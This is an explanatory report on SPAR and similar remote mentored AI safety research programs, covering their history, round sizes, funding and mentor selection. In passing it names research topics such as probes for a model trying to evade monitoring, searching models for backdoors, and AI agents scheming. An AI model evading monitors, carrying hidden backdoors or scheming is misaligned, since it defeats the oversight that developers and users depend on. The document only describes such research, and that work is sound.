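# SPAR and other remote mentored research programs in AI safety

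## What are SPAR and programs like it?

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, online program in which newcomers to AI safety spend about three months on a research project under an experienced researcher. These researchers, called mentors, propose the projects. People apply to individual projects, and each mentor chooses which applicants to take on as mentees. Mentees choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week, and the mentor supervises them for 2 to 10 hours a week. According to SPAR's home page, *Research program for AI risks*, mentees get research experience and guidance, and mentors get help with their projects.

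SPAR grew out of a student club at the University of California, Berkeley. Kairos, a nonprofit that brings people into AI safety and policy work, now runs it and also supports AI safety groups at universities. Other organizations run similar programs, which can be called "remote mentored programs". In these programs, newcomers work online, usually part-time, on a defined project supervised by a more experienced researcher. They fall between courses in which people read about AI safety and full-time fellowships and jobs in the field.

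### What the projects are about

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. A system might pursue something its developers never intended, or people might use a working system for destructive ends. The "alignment" in SPAR's name refers to the first problem, getting a system to do what its developers intend. SPAR mentors also run projects on the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), on biological attacks that AI might make easier, and on AI's effects on society and the economy.

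Technical researchers work on the AI systems themselves, mostly through experiments and sometimes through mathematics. For example, for the 2026 edition of AI Safety Camp, another online program, Adrians Skapars proposed a project on probes, which are simple classifiers that monitor a model for signs of worrying behavior. A probe that does well on the data its builders used may fail on new data or on inputs designed to fool it. Skapars wanted a team to find out when probes fail and make them more reliable, including when the model is trying to evade monitoring. Technical research also includes interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internals.

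People in policy and governance work on the rules and institutions around AI. In the same edition of the camp, Joel Christoph planned a project on permits for large training runs, which governments might one day hand out or auction if they cap the computing power used to train large models. Most designs for such a market assume that the regulator sees everything and that companies report honestly. Christoph planned to build a simulation without those assumptions, in which AI labs and cloud providers decide what to train and what to report while facing only a risk of an audit. The team would then compare ways of allocating the permits and produce working code, a short paper and a checklist for regulators.

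Both projects involve programming, but technical and policy research differ in what the researcher is trying to understand. In these examples, one studies a model and the other studies a regulator and the firms under it. Some projects fit both categories. SPAR's security projects, for instance, include "hardware-enabled governance", meaning mechanisms in computer chips that would help enforce rules about their use, and either an engineer or a lawyer could work on that. Mentors look for different backgrounds depending on the project. SPAR mentions machine learning, computer science, mathematics, biology and physics on the technical side, and law, economics, political science and international relations on the policy side.

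SPAR also asks every prospective mentor for a clear theory of change, an explanation of how the project, if it works, would make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. A biosecurity project doesn't have to be about AI, as long as its results could help prevent or limit an attack made possible by AI. The organizers will rarely accept one that needs a laboratory, because mentees work from home on their computers.

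### The gap that mentored programs fill

Most people first learn about AI safety in a course, and courses are easy to find. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a running list of ways into the field, gives November deadlines for two courses from the training organization BlueDot alone, one on strategy for artificial general intelligence and one on the governance of the most advanced AI. Other courses teach technical skills. AI Safety Montréal, a local group, offers a free course called *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, in which participants spend their Saturdays working through the materials of ARENA, a training program for alignment engineers whose curriculum anyone can use. The course requires Python and a grounding in linear algebra, calculus and probability, and an instructor helps participants who get stuck.

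Neither kind of course gives its graduates what a research employer wants to see, which is evidence that they have made progress on an open question. Full-time fellowships can supply that evidence, but they have few places. Larkin cites an estimate from a roadmap on the online forum LessWrong that the selective ones accept a smaller share of applicants than the part-time remote programs do. They also require people to leave a job or a degree for several months and often to move to another country. So a newcomer can easily need research experience to get research experience. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) describes being in this position, after applying for short research jobs for several years with some success and then applying in AI safety specifically for some months, mostly without success.

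Remote mentored programs lower both barriers. SPAR does not require research experience, and many of its mentees have none. Mentees also do not have to leave a job or drop classes, because they can still find five hours a week for the program.

Put in order, the stages of entry look roughly like this:

1. an introductory course, to learn what the problems are;
2. technical training or independent work, such as reproducing the results of a published paper or, on the policy side, building up writing samples;
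3. a part-time project under a mentor;
4. a full-time fellowship;
5. a research job, a doctorate or an organization of one's own.

The best-known program at the fourth stage is MATS, a selective fellowship in which fellows work full-time under established researchers, mostly in person, for about three months. (The initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, but older pages give a different full name.) Larkin describes mentored research programs, including full-time ones, as the most common way into a research role from outside the field.

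Few people go through these stages one at a time. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* invites applicants of every background and does not require prior AI safety experience, so a strong programmer might go straight to the fourth stage. SPAR takes mid-career professionals as well as undergraduates. People also return to earlier stages as mentors or project leads. SPAR's minimum for mentors is about the level of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS graduate, and AI Safety Camp counts an earlier camp or a MATS fellowship as enough research experience to lead a project. A person can therefore be a mentee one year and, after a fellowship, supervise newcomers a year or two later.

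### Rounds, Demo Day and counterfactual impact

SPAR runs in rounds, each named for its season and lasting from applications to final presentations. For Spring 2026, mentors applied between November 5 and December 5. The organizers announced the chosen mentors on December 15 and opened the project list to prospective mentees on December 17, with applications due by January 14. Mentees heard back in the first week of February, and the research period ran from February 16 to May 16. The whole round took more than six months, including three months of research. Teams may continue their work afterwards.

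Each round ends with Demo Day, an online event where teams present their work in posters and short talks to researchers and possible employers. The Spring 2025 event took place in May in Gather Town, a virtual meeting space, and featured more than forty technical and governance projects (SPAR, 2025). Guests come from organizations such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, and MATS, so mentees may be presenting to people who run programs or organizations they could join next.

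A program's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. The term comes up whenever people argue about whether programs like SPAR are worth their cost. SPAR's home page quotes a former mentee, Greta, who received an offer of an AI safety role at Google during the program and felt that SPAR had helped. Measuring SPAR's counterfactual impact on her career would require knowing what she would have done if SPAR had turned her down. SPAR may have made no difference to the offer, or it may have brought it forward by a year. The impact on the field is even harder to measure, because someone else would probably have taken the job if Greta had not, so it depends on how much better she does the job than that person would have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without SPAR, so lists of alumni and their employers are weaker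 evidence of its impact than they seem.

### Four features that tell the programs apart

Programs for newcomers have confusingly varied names, including fellowships, camps, courses and residencies. SPAR calls itself both a research program and a research fellowship on the same page. The name is a less useful guide to a program than how much time it takes, where it happens, whether it pays participants, and who comes up with the research idea.

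| Program | Time | Place | Pay | Source of the research idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Part-time: 5–20 hours a week for three months | Remote | Unpaid; projects can apply for research expenses | The mentor |
| MATS | Full-time: 40 hours a week for 12 weeks | In person in Berkeley or London; remote by exception | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | Mentor and fellow, in proportions that vary |
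| AI Safety Camp | Part-time: about 10 hours a week for three months | Remote | Usually unpaid; some stipends for low-income countries if funds allow | The project lead, who also works in the team |
| AI Safety Montréal's technical course | Part-time: up to 14 Saturdays | In person in Montréal | Free to attend | None; participants study set materials |

Part-time programs vary widely in hours, and two people who both list a "three-month research project" on a résumé may have done very different amounts of research. A SPAR mentee works between about 65 and 250 hours over a research period of roughly thirteen weeks. AI Safety Camp expects 10 hours a week from everyone, or 140 hours over the fourteen weeks of its 2026 edition. A MATS fellow works 480 hours in twelve weeks, nearly twice the SPAR maximum and more than seven times the minimum.

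MATS will consider remote participation case by case but strongly encourages people to attend in person, because its organizers see daily contact with other fellows and nearby safety researchers as a core part of the experience. Remote programs give up that contact, but they can take people who can't relocate because of visas, family or jobs, and they don't need housing or offices. In a fundraising appeal for its next edition, AI Safety Camp listed hosting researchers outside the usual hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area as part of its track record.

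SPAR's organizers called it a volunteer program in *Mentor*, a 2025 advertisement. Its grants, up to $30,000 per project, cover research costs such as computing power and paid access to AI models, not living expenses. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it called for project leads for 2026, and said that any it found would go to participants in low-income countries. The lack of pay fits the short hours, since people can work unpaid for an evening or two a week alongside whatever supports them, but hardly anyone without savings could do so for forty hours.

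Who comes up with the project idea varies most of all, even within a single program. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists research streams, each under one or more mentors. The mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity set the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. Mentors from the AI company Anthropic pitch projects at the start, let fellows pitch their own, and allow about a week for trying things out before fellows state their preferences. One biosecurity mentor gives the fellow wide latitude, subject only to the mentor's agreement. Research fellows at GovAI, a London research organization that works on AI governance, have even more freedom. They spend three months on a project of their own choice, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

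At SPAR, by contrast, the mentor writes the proposal before any mentee applies, and has to limit it to what part-time newcomers can manage in three months. This spares beginners the part of research they are least equipped for, since judging whether a question is both important and answerable takes experience they don't yet have. But they also get less practice than GovAI fellows at choosing questions, which is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

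## How did SPAR grow from a student club project to hundreds of participants?

### Forerunners at Stanford and Oxford

SPAR took its name from the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, which the student group Stanford AI Alignment ran at Stanford University. When students at Berkeley decided to start their own program, Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher shared Stanford's materials with them. The Berkeley students drew heavily on those materials and kept the name, except that "in" became "on" in some early announcements and later "for".

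The other model was OxAI Safety Labs, a set of student projects run by the OxAI Safety Hub at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended £10,540 for the hub. The Oxford organizers took an active part in assigning project tasks. The Berkeley organizers left that to the mentors, which meant SPAR could grow much larger. An organizer who assigns tasks has to understand every project and keep up with it, so a club with a few organizers can run only a handful. If mentors assign the tasks, each extra project takes the organizers some advertising and correspondence at the start and very little work afterwards.

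### The first round, Spring 2023

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) started its reading group in the fall of 2022 and was running a research program a few months later. SPAR (2023) describes the round in detail, including its mistakes, partly for people who might want to organize something similar.

A few weeks before the semester began, the organizers asked AI safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco to propose projects and list the qualifications they wanted in a student. Twelve responded. Some worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, some at the nonprofits FAR AI and Redwood Research, and one at Anthropic. Most of the projects required strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

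SPAR's published list has eleven projects, one of them with two supervisors. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, proposed an "auditing game" in which the team would search small models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Asa Cooper Stickland wanted to find out to what extent language models can identify gaps in their own knowledge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic proposed that his students work on open-source software, rather than a research question, to build the skills a research engineer needs.

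SPAR was intended as a campus program, but the organizers also opened a second application form to people outside Berkeley. Berkeley students had about a week to apply, which is normal for technology clubs there. The mentors, many of whom interviewed applicants personally, accepted 17 of the 34 Berkeley applicants and 21 of the 62 others, so outsiders filled more than half of the 38 places. Half of the Berkeley applicants got in, compared with about a third of the others, which may be partly because mentors saw the Berkeley applications first.

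Berkeley participants could earn research credits through the group's faculty advisor, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The organizers did not want to restrict the program to people who already knew about AI safety, since their own reading group was so new, but they required anyone without the equivalent of an introductory course to enroll in a class that BASIS students taught. During the semester they held a weekend retreat with Stanford AI Alignment, and the round ended with presentations.

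The organizers began planning only about a month before the semester. One of them had expected three to five projects and was not ready for a dozen. A single organizer did most of the work, much of which was email between applicants and mentors. The organizers had not applied for funding, because time was short and they had heard that similar student programs could not get any. With no budget, they could not immediately reimburse people for computing costs.

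Once the projects were under way, the organizers had much less to do. This made the round manageable for a student club, but it also left them with little idea which projects were going off track, so they could not step in to help. They wrote that they would want to stay better informed in future.

### The case for one program across many universities

The organizers still wanted SPAR to grow, and they argued that it should do so by joining universities together. They thought a university AI safety group exists mainly to produce researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. Introductory reading courses had spread from group to group, but nothing equally common existed for technically strong students who had finished one. Many groups had tried running small research programs but had too few people to organize them and too few researchers to supervise the projects.

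Central administration was meant to help with both. One team could write the application form, advertise the projects and handle the correspondence for every campus. A club with no AI safety researchers nearby could send its students to mentors elsewhere. Mentors would choose from a larger pool of applicants and could ask more of them.

The organizers also thought they could find mentors whom other programs passed over. MATS set a very high bar for mentors, and most were well established. A graduate student or MATS fellow with a project ready might be able to guide a few undergraduates but had no easy way to find them. In Spring 2023, four of the twelve supervisors were of this kind, listed with a MATS affiliation next to their university or institute.

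A central program reduces paperwork, since ten clubs running their own programs would write ten application forms and pester the same researchers ten times. It also helps somewhat with the supply of mentors, because a central team can bring in people who would otherwise have had no students. It is less suited to oversight. An organizer on the same campus can run into the students and ask how things are going, whereas a central team has to build a system for finding out. The Berkeley organizers had already lost track of a dozen projects, and adding universities would make the problem worse unless somebody was responsible for solving it.

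Another reason they gave for running research projects was that the results show who has the potential to become a researcher. A reader on LessWrong objected that evaluations of newcomers are noisy. The reader argued that a poor result is weak evidence of what someone could do later, and that a good one may be partly due to luck or stronger teammates. This objection matters more as a program grows, since employers and fellowships see more résumés that list a SPAR project and have to decide how much weight to give it.

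### From three clubs to Kairos

In the fall of 2023, groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran SPAR together, matching students around the world with advisors, as mentors were then called. They looked for senior graduate students, faculty and professionals as advisors, and for undergraduates and junior graduate students to work under them. The organizers took applications in two waves because Stanford, which teaches in quarters, starts later than Berkeley and Georgia Tech, which teach in semesters. According to Gaurav Sett, who announced the second wave, the first had 18 projects, mostly in alignment research, and the organizers hoped for more governance and engineering projects in the second.

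The same three groups organized the next round, in spring 2024. Project proposals were due by January 22 and student applications by February 14, with the earliest projects to finish in mid-May. The organizers kept the two waves but described them as a way to coordinate rather than as strict windows, since they were reviewing applications as they arrived.

Lauren M (2024) wrote in *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* that a small team outside the university groups now ran SPAR and that non-students could apply. The summer round ran online from June 14 to September 10. SPAR no longer had to fit around university semesters or depend on student organizers who would graduate. But the new team had no club or university supporting it and would need to find funding.

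SPAR does not appear to have run in the fall of 2024. On November 5, *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) invited mentors to apply for Spring 2025 and announced that Kairos would run the program from that round on. Kairos had been founded only a few months earlier, in mid-2024, and had begun by supporting university groups.

Kairos offered mentors two terms that made them easier to recruit. It could pay for computing, which the Berkeley students had not been able to do promptly. Mentors could also propose a project and look at the applications without committing to run it until they accepted someone, so researchers who were unsure about taking on students had little to lose by submitting a proposal.

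According to Kairos (2026), its strategy for most of its history was to concentrate on programs in which each extra participant costs little, and SPAR was one of the two main examples. In 2023, a dozen projects had been too much for one student to organize. In January 2026, Kairos had only three staff members and was about to start a SPAR round with more than 130 projects, while also supporting student groups at dozens of universities.

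In a mid-2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, Kairos said that SPAR had outgrown the staff time available for it. The new head would probably hire research managers and might add a third round each year. Later in 2026, after filling the post, Kairos confirmed that it wanted research managers to support newer and less experienced mentors, along with better follow-up for mentees. After their first semester, the Berkeley organizers had also wished for someone whose job was to notice when a project was in trouble. By the time it filled the post, Kairos had grown to twelve people, and it aimed for eighteen by the end of the year.

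### The rounds in numbers

The table lists projects offered separately from projects that ran, because Kairos explicitly allows mentors to drop a project if they find no suitable applicants. A dash means the organizers do not seem to have published a figure.

| Round | Organizers | Projects offered | Projects that ran | Mentees | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Berkeley club | about 12 | about 12 | 38 | 96 |
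| Fall 2023 | Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford clubs | – | 18 in the first of two waves | – | – |
| Spring 2024 | The same three clubs | – | – | – | – |
| Summer 2024 | Small independent team | – | – | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | Kairos | 46 | at least 43 | about 165 | – |
| Fall 2025 | Kairos | more than 80 | 80 | 309 | – |
| Spring 2026 | Kairos | 137 | – | more than 400 | 2,400 |
| Fall 2026 | Kairos | – | – | well over 500 expected | 6,000 |

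SPAR offered 46 projects in Spring 2025, and its Demo Day program lists 43 of them with the names of everyone on each. Counting each name once gives about 165 mentees. The other three projects may never have started, or may have started but had nothing to present. Some mentees may also have dropped out before Demo Day, so mentors may have accepted more than 165.

For Fall 2025, SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 mentees. Kairos later counted 80 projects and 309 mentees, in 55 countries. Kairos's count of 80 probably refers to projects that went ahead. When SPAR announced more than 130 projects for Spring 2026, it called this an increase of about 50 percent, which would put the number offered in Fall 2025 closer to 90.

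The round had 309 mentees instead of the expected 200. Kairos chooses the mentors, but each mentor decides how many people to take, and small increases across 80 projects add up. The Berkeley organizer who expected three to five projects had also guessed far too low.

The Spring 2026 project list on SPAR's website had 137 entries by the time mentors had made their choices. Kairos does not seem to have announced how many mentees were accepted. The nearest figure is in a job advertisement from a few months later, which lists more than 400 mentees, more than 130 mentors and more than 2,000 applicants per round. No earlier round was close to that size, so the numbers must describe Spring 2026.

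That was the only round in the first half of the year. Kairos (2026), in *Kairos's Quick takes*, had warned applicants in January that there would probably be no other until the fall. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a Fall 2026 application deadline of July 17 for mentors in *Mentor a SPAR Fall 2026 Research Project* (2026) and August 18 for mentees in *SPAR Mentee* (2026). Kairos received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It attributed the increase to growing public interest in AI safety and said many applicants mentioned recent events such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. It expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

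Kairos also says that SPAR has quintupled in size since it took over. SPAR has roughly tripled since Spring 2025, Kairos's first round, growing from about 165 mentees to somewhat over 500. The claim fits if Kairos is comparing with the last round before it took over and that round had around 100 mentees, which is plausible.

Most of SPAR's growth came from adding projects, and only a small part came from larger teams. In Spring 2023 there were 38 mentees on about 12 projects, a little over three per project. In Fall 2025 there were 309 on 80 projects, nearly four per project. The number of mentees rose about eightfold and the number of projects nearly sevenfold. In Spring 2026 the average was around three mentees per project again, if nearly all the listed projects ran and the number of mentees was not far above 400.

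Two unusually large teams may explain why the average team was slightly larger in 2025. Projects at the Spring 2025 Demo Day averaged about four mentees, but one on how groups of people and AI systems can share values had 24, and another on economic risks from advanced AI had 17. Without those two, the average falls to 3.3, and the median team had three mentees. Six projects had only one mentee.

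A mentee in a typical team therefore shares a mentor with about two other people, much as in the first round at Berkeley. SPAR grew by adding projects rather than enlarging teams, and for every three or four extra mentees it needs another project, usually with another mentor. SPAR says it did not lower its standards for mentors between Fall 2025 and Spring 2026, when the number of projects grew by half. If that is right, there were many qualified researchers it had not yet reached.

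The averages don't show how much attention each mentee gets. A mentor with three mentees may spend two hours a week on them or ten hours, and some mentors run several projects at once. In Spring 2025, Stefan Heimersheim supervised three projects with a total of seven mentees.

### Who pays for SPAR

The first round ran on volunteer time, without a grant. Later, before Kairos took over, SPAR found a funder. Open Philanthropy's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* records a recommended grant of $189,350 to support matching aspiring researchers with mentors. But Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists what is evidently the same grant at $13,300. Neither seems to have explained the difference. Perhaps Open Philanthropy reduced the grant when SPAR moved to Kairos and no longer needed its own budget. The smaller amount would not pay one person's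 salary for long, and SPAR did not necessarily spend the larger one.

Good Ventures also lists a grant of $886,285 to Kairos for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship programs for AI safety groups. That description fits Kairos's work with university clubs better than it fits SPAR. Open Philanthropy closed its program for funding university AI safety groups and handed most of that work to Kairos, which it said had a strong team and a substantive track record.

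In 2026, Kairos announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving over two years. Kairos called it one of the funder's largest commitments ever to bringing people into AI safety. Spread evenly, that is $25 million a year, nearly thirty times the entire earlier grant.

Kairos did not say how much of the $50 million is for SPAR. The money also has to cover the university groups, a residency for people who start and run projects, a series of in-person workshops, an incubator for new organizations, a team that refers promising people to employers, and another team for short-term projects with "a large initial budget". One of the ten jobs Kairos was advertising at the time was for SPAR, although it had recently hired a new head for the program. So SPAR will get more money than before, but most of the $50 million is probably for other things.

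SPAR's direct costs are hard to estimate from outside. It helps projects with computing and other research expenses but does not seem to have published how much it spends on them per round. Many projects need little computing, and Kairos has said that it was trying to keep such costs down, though it now plans to stop doing so.

The largest contribution to a round is the mentees' unpaid time, which isn't counted in any grant. At 5 to 20 hours a week, 400 mentees work roughly 26,000 to 100,000 hours over three months, about a year of full-time work for 13 to 50 people. Mentors also supervise without pay. In mid-2026, Kairos was considering stipends for mentees, mentors, or both, among other changes.

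## Who are the mentors, and why do they take part?

### How researchers become mentors

SPAR publishes an open call for mentors before each round, and its staff also approach people directly. Kairos included outreach to both mentors and mentees among the duties when it advertised for a generalist. SPAR asked each researcher for a written project proposal in its call for Spring 2026.

The proposal has to suit a team that the mentor can realistically supervise. Two researchers can propose a project together. SPAR reviews proposals before it opens applications to mentees, so mentees don't apply to projects that the organizers later reject.

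Kairos has to review mentors' proposals quickly. The Spring 2026 call gave November 30 as the mentors' deadline, while SPAR's website gave December 5. Even with the earlier date, Kairos's tiny staff had only about two weeks to review proposals that arrived on the last day. That is enough time to read a proposal and look up its author, but probably not to interview everyone at length. SPAR does not seem to have published how many proposals it turned down.

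Earlier organizers did even less screening. SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*, written for the Summer 2024 round, said there was no application process for mentors. The organizers expected to host and promote every proposal and contacted a mentor privately if a project did not meet their guidelines.

### The eligibility rule

Besides its usual standard, at least the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, SPAR has rules about what people at each level may propose. SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, its page for Spring 2026 mentors, sets them out:

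- Senior graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, faculty and professionals at labs may propose any project within SPAR's scope.
- Junior graduate students and MATS fellows must propose something close to the research they already do.
- Anyone else needs credentials that make it very clear they can lead the project in question.
- Undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional circumstances.

The usual standard is therefore not a strict minimum, since a junior graduate student may be years away from being a late-stage one. SPAR compensates for this inexperience by restricting the topic. A second-year doctoral student may know the narrow subject of their thesis as well as anyone and can tell a mentee whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, but would be a much worse judge of a project in a neighboring field.

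In its call for Fall 2025, SPAR said that mentors need research experience but don't need to have supervised anyone before, and it promised guidance to new mentors. This widens the pool considerably, because few researchers at the level of a late-stage doctoral student have managed a team. It also means some mentees are learning to do research under someone who is still learning to supervise.

On its mentor page from around Spring 2025, SPAR said that it welcomed mentors with various levels of experience and adjusted how rigorous their proposals had to be accordingly. Presumably it accepted a sketch from a professor but required a worked-out plan from a first-time mentor.

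### Who the mentors are

SPAR said the mentors for its Spring 2026 projects came from organizations including Google DeepMind, the think tank RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. It also listed universities including Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT.

These names are accurate, but they could mislead a reader about who a typical mentor is. The 137 projects on SPAR's website have 124 named mentors in total. Three of the mentors list RAND as their affiliation, three Apollo Research, two Google DeepMind and one UK AISI. These nine people, about 7 percent of the mentors, have eleven projects.

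Some mentors take part in a personal capacity, as SPAR noted in its announcement. Gabriel Kulp, who lists RAND and Oregon State University as affiliations, offered two security projects and stated on both that RAND did not endorse them. So a mentor's affiliation with a well-known organization doesn't necessarily mean that the organization is involved in the project, has approved it, or will look at the results.

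Mentors from universities are much more common. More than a third of the projects have at least one mentor who lists a university. Sixteen projects have a mentor who lists MATS or the Anthropic Fellows program, more than the four famous organizations combined. Seven mentors describe themselves only as independent. Many of the rest work at small nonprofits, policy institutes and startups.

It is much harder to tell how senior the mentors are, because the list gives their affiliations but hardly ever their positions. Only three give any indication of rank: Andrew Draganov is a postdoctoral researcher, Jack Morris has a doctorate and leads research at the company Engram, and Santiago Aranguri is a research scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, on leave from a doctorate at New York University. Among the others, Dawn Song is a professor at Berkeley, but a doctoral student there would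 have the same affiliation. Neither SPAR nor Kairos appears to have published the share of senior mentors, so finding it would require looking up all 124 people and deciding what counts as senior.

The number of projects also overstates how many people are available to supervise them, because 38 of the 124 mentors appear on more than one project. Charles Martinet offered six, four with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and two with the French Center for AI Safety. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute offered four on biosecurity, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered four on governance. He is apparently the same Aaron Scher who passed Stanford's materials to the Berkeley students in 2023.

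SPAR lets mentors run as many projects as they like, provided they give each one the time they promised in the proposal. Six projects at two hours each would take twelve hours a week, which is a lot for someone with a full-time job. But mentors can drop projects, so a long list of proposals may just be a way to find out which ones attract good people.

### From fellow to mentor

In 2023, the Berkeley organizers reasonably accepted graduate students and MATS fellows as mentors, because a student on a first project mostly needs help with things a graduate student already knows, such as which experiment to run first and when to give up on one. SPAR said at the time that it hoped to attract senior researchers too by letting mentors be as selective as they liked.

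The argument is a little weaker now that SPAR accepts doctoral students and mid-career professionals. A recent fellow may end up supervising someone with a much longer career, though usually in a different field. This can work well if the mentee mainly needs to learn about AI safety. A capable researcher who wants to learn how to choose important questions has more to gain from a senior mentor, but senior mentors are scarce throughout AI safety.

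A fellowship is a natural way to become a mentor, because fellows leave with research experience, a subject they know well and usually more ideas than they have time to pursue. One researcher describes taking this route in *Threat models for AI-enabled crisis instability*, a 2026 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The researcher co-wrote a paper on scheming by AI agents at LASR Labs, a full-time research program in London, under the supervision of David Lindner of Google DeepMind, and began supervising two SPAR teams with five mentees in all in September 2026.

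The teams are part of a larger project on what could happen if states let AI agents make strategic decisions during a crisis. Three mentees do technical work and two work on governance. They are building a simulation in which two agents bargain, and the mentor will use the results to estimate how such crises might escalate. The mentor sets the direction and reviews the work, and any mentee who leads a set of experiments will be first author when the team writes them up.

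### What mentors get out of it

The researcher on Manifund benefits mainly from the mentees' labor. The larger project needs measurements that nobody has made yet, and five mentees can make many more than one person working half-time. SPAR also contributes $3,000 in project funding but does not pay for the mentor's time. The researcher is therefore trying to raise $48,000 elsewhere to cover that time, out of a total budget of $70,000.

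SPAR also handles the advertising and most of the administration. An independent researcher or one at a small nonprofit might have no other practical way to reach hundreds of potential assistants.

Junior mentors can also find out whether they like leading research and are good at it. SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* calls mentoring an important and neglected skill in AI safety. The experience may be more useful to a doctoral student who hopes to lead a team than to a professor who already has one. SPAR lets the student practice on a three-month project that nobody's salary depends on.

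Mentors with money to hire can use the program to assess possible employees. They can watch someone work for three months, including when the project is going badly. The hiring process for the head of SPAR, as Kairos described it, included a 45-minute interview and a three-day paid work trial. SPAR says that many mentors hire their mentees or invite them back for other projects, though it gives no numbers. This is of little use to graduate students or independent researchers with no jobs to offer, though they can recommend good mentees to others.

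Some mentors return for another round. In an earlier SPAR project, Georg Lange's team built AI agents that explain individual features inside language models. For Spring 2026, Lange proposed extending the work to whole circuits, which are groups of features that work together. Lange presumably thought the first project was worth the effort. SPAR does not seem to publish the share of mentors who return, which would be better evidence of whether mentors find the work worthwhile than a few examples.

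### What mentoring costs in hours

Suppose a mentor gives 5 hours a week for 13 weeks to three mentees who each work 10 hours a week. The mentor works 65 hours and the mentees work a total of 390, or six hours for each hour the mentor works.

If the mentor would otherwise have done the same research alone, mentoring saves time only if an hour of a mentee's work achieves more than ten minutes of the mentor's own. Beginners can miss even this low threshold, since a mentee might spend three weeks on a bug that the mentor would have found in an hour. The 65 hours also leave out the proposal, the applications and any interviews. If those take another 20 hours, the mentor has spent 85 hours, and the threshold rises to about thirteen minutes.

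Meetings take up much of a mentor's time. In 2025, SPAR expected mentors to meet the whole team every week and each mentee individually every week or two. For a mentor with three mentees, a one-hour team meeting and a half-hour meeting with each mentee take two and a half hours a week. A mentor who gives five hours a week then has two and a half hours left to read code and drafts and answer messages. A mentor who gives only two hours could hold the same team meeting and see each mentee every other week, but would have about fifteen minutes a week left, so mentees would mostly have to solve their own problems or each other's.

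Many mentors would not have done the project alone because they don't have time for most of their ideas. For them, mentoring makes sense if the finished project is worth 65 or 85 hours, which it may be even if the mentees work slowly. Mentors who care mainly about training new researchers can also count what the mentees learn as a benefit, even when the project fails.

Senior researchers usually give up more when they spend 65 hours on mentoring, since they could do more with the time and need the practice less. An unpaid program will therefore probably attract mostly mentors who are earlier in their careers, along with some senior researchers who especially want to train newcomers or need help with a neglected project. Stipends, which Kairos has considered, might help independent researchers who live on grants, but they would probably have to be large to sway a well-paid employee of an AI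 company.

### Did SPAR keep its bar for mentors?

In a footnote to its Spring 2026 announcement, SPAR says it kept the same bar for mentors while the number of projects grew by half, but it gives no supporting figures. The claim is worth checking because an organization that wants to grow is tempted to accept weaker mentors.

SPAR's published criteria are one place to look. For the first intercollegiate round, SPAR's *For Mentors* invited graduate students, faculty and professionals and asked for as little as one hour a week. Later organizers asked for more:

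| Round | Who could mentor | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | Graduate students, faculty, professionals and others clearly qualified to lead their project | At least 1 |
| Summer 2024 | The same; organizers hosted proposals by default | At least 1 |
| Spring 2025 | Senior graduate students and above on any AI safety topic; junior ones and MATS fellows near their own research | 2–10 |
| Fall 2025 | Graduate students, academics, full-time or independent researchers, and former full-time fellows | 2–15 |
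| Spring 2026 | Usually the level of a late-stage doctoral student or MATS fellow; nearly the same topic rules as in Spring 2025 | 2–10 |

The wording of the Spring 2026 call was, if anything, slightly stricter than that of the Fall 2025 call, which had mentioned graduate students without saying how far along they should be. But reviewers can apply the same wording more or less generously, particularly when deciding whether someone's credentials are clear enough.

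The program could also have grown without accepting weaker mentors. SPAR took biosecurity projects for the first time in Spring 2026, and the list has thirteen of them from nine mentors. If Fall 2025 had about 90 projects, biosecurity accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Existing mentors may also have offered more projects each, and Kairos may have had more applicants to choose from. In its advertisement for a generalist, Kairos said that applications had doubled each round. It did not separate mentors from mentees, but if mentor applications also doubled, Kairos could have accepted 50% more mentors while rejecting a larger share of those who applied.

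So the claim is plausible, but even if it is true, the average mentor may be less experienced than before. If the strongest researchers who wanted to mentor had already joined by Fall 2025, and most of the newcomers only just met the standard, average experience would fall even though the standard stayed the same. Kairos's later plan to hire research managers for less experienced mentors shows that it thinks some of them need more help than they have been getting. It doesn't show that standards fell, because SPAR has had junior mentors from the beginning.

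Kairos could support the claim by publishing how many proposals it received and accepted in each round, and how many of the accepted mentors were at each career stage. The acceptance rate alone would not be enough, since the applicants might have been stronger in one round than in the other. Ratings from mentees would also help, although they depend partly on who the mentees were and how much support SPAR gave them.

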